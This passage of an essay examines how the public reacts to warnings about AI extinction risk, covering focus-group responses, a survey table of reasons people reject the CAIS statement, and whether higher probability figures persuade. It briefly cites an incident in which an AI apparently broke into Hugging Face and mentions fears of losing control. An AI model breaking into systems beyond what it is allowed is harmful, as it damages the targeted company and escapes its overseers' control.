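The Hugging Face account is also a good story, which makes the result hard to interpret. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier experiment with short fictional stories that researchers drafted with ChatGPT in 2023. It concludes that vivid stories may be an effective way to highlight the risks, particularly if they put a human face on them. A made-up story provides no evidence that the danger is real. If the Hugging Face account worked only because it was vivid, an equally vivid made-up story might have worked as well, but Engagious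 didn't test one.

The incident also doesn't support everything that came after it in the script. It should make you more confident that people may lose control of more capable systems, but breaking into a company is far from killing everyone. Participants compared the account to *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so some may have relied on films to imagine how one could lead to the other.

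### Why some people reject the warning

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. An early survey by the research group Rethink Priorities found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why, and 31 per cent disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their comments.

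| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | A typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments that use AI against their own people are a greater danger |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | AI will do only what people program it to do |
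| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace the technology |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% | AI has no emotions, so it has no reason to take over |

People said that extinction wouldn't happen or that something else was more urgent. None of the recurring reasons resembles the objection from Pascal's mugging, that vast stakes are being used to make up for a tiny probability. The statement gave people little reason to raise that objection, since it mentions no probability, future generations or sacrifice. The objection may therefore matter much more among people who have read arguments like Bostrom's than among the public.

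The most common objection may partly be a reaction to the wording. Many people objected specifically to the comparison with pandemics or nuclear war, and Rethink Priorities notes that they might still support action on AI. A speaker who compares AI to nuclear war to show that the risk is serious could instead start an argument about which is worse.

Those who said "not yet" were often right about the AI of 2023. But waiting makes sense only if there will be time to deal with the danger later, and few of them said why there would be. One respondent, who had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, observed that nothing had happened in the 39 years since. The Hugging Face incident is a better reply to some of these comments than an argument would be, especially to the claim that AI does only what people tell it to do, but it isn't a reply to the view that climate change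 is more urgent.

### Would a higher number persuade more people?

Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment that varies only the probability in a warning about AI. So although a 10 per cent risk makes a much stronger argument than a one-in-a-billion risk, no one has directly measured whether it is more persuasive.

The closest evidence comes from the AI Impacts survey, where the argument that did worst included the claim that experts gave substantial credence to human extinction, "e.g. 5%". The median respondent had put the risk at 11 per cent before reading it. One reader suggested that people may have moved towards the experts' number, which was lower than most respondents' own estimates.

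If that is what happened, a figure a speaker finds alarming can reassure an audience that expected worse. The same audience might have raised its estimates on hearing 30 per cent. But the expert argument differed from the others in much more than the number it gave, and only about 45 people read it. Those readers may simply have distrusted experts, as the conservatives in the Engagious groups distrusted executives.

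A higher number could also backfire. A listener who thinks the risk is about 1 per cent might take 10 per cent seriously but dismiss a speaker who says 70. Even a listener who accepts the higher number may not act on it. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, the median American said extinction would need a probability of 30 per cent to become society's very highest priority, so an estimate that rose from 1 per cent to 10 would still be well below that threshold.

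The publicity around Hubinger's estimate in September 2026 doesn't settle the matter either. Even if YouGov repeated its 2025 question and found more people worried, his figure would be only one possible cause, because respondents could also have heard about Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call for a slowdown and the attack on Hugging Face.
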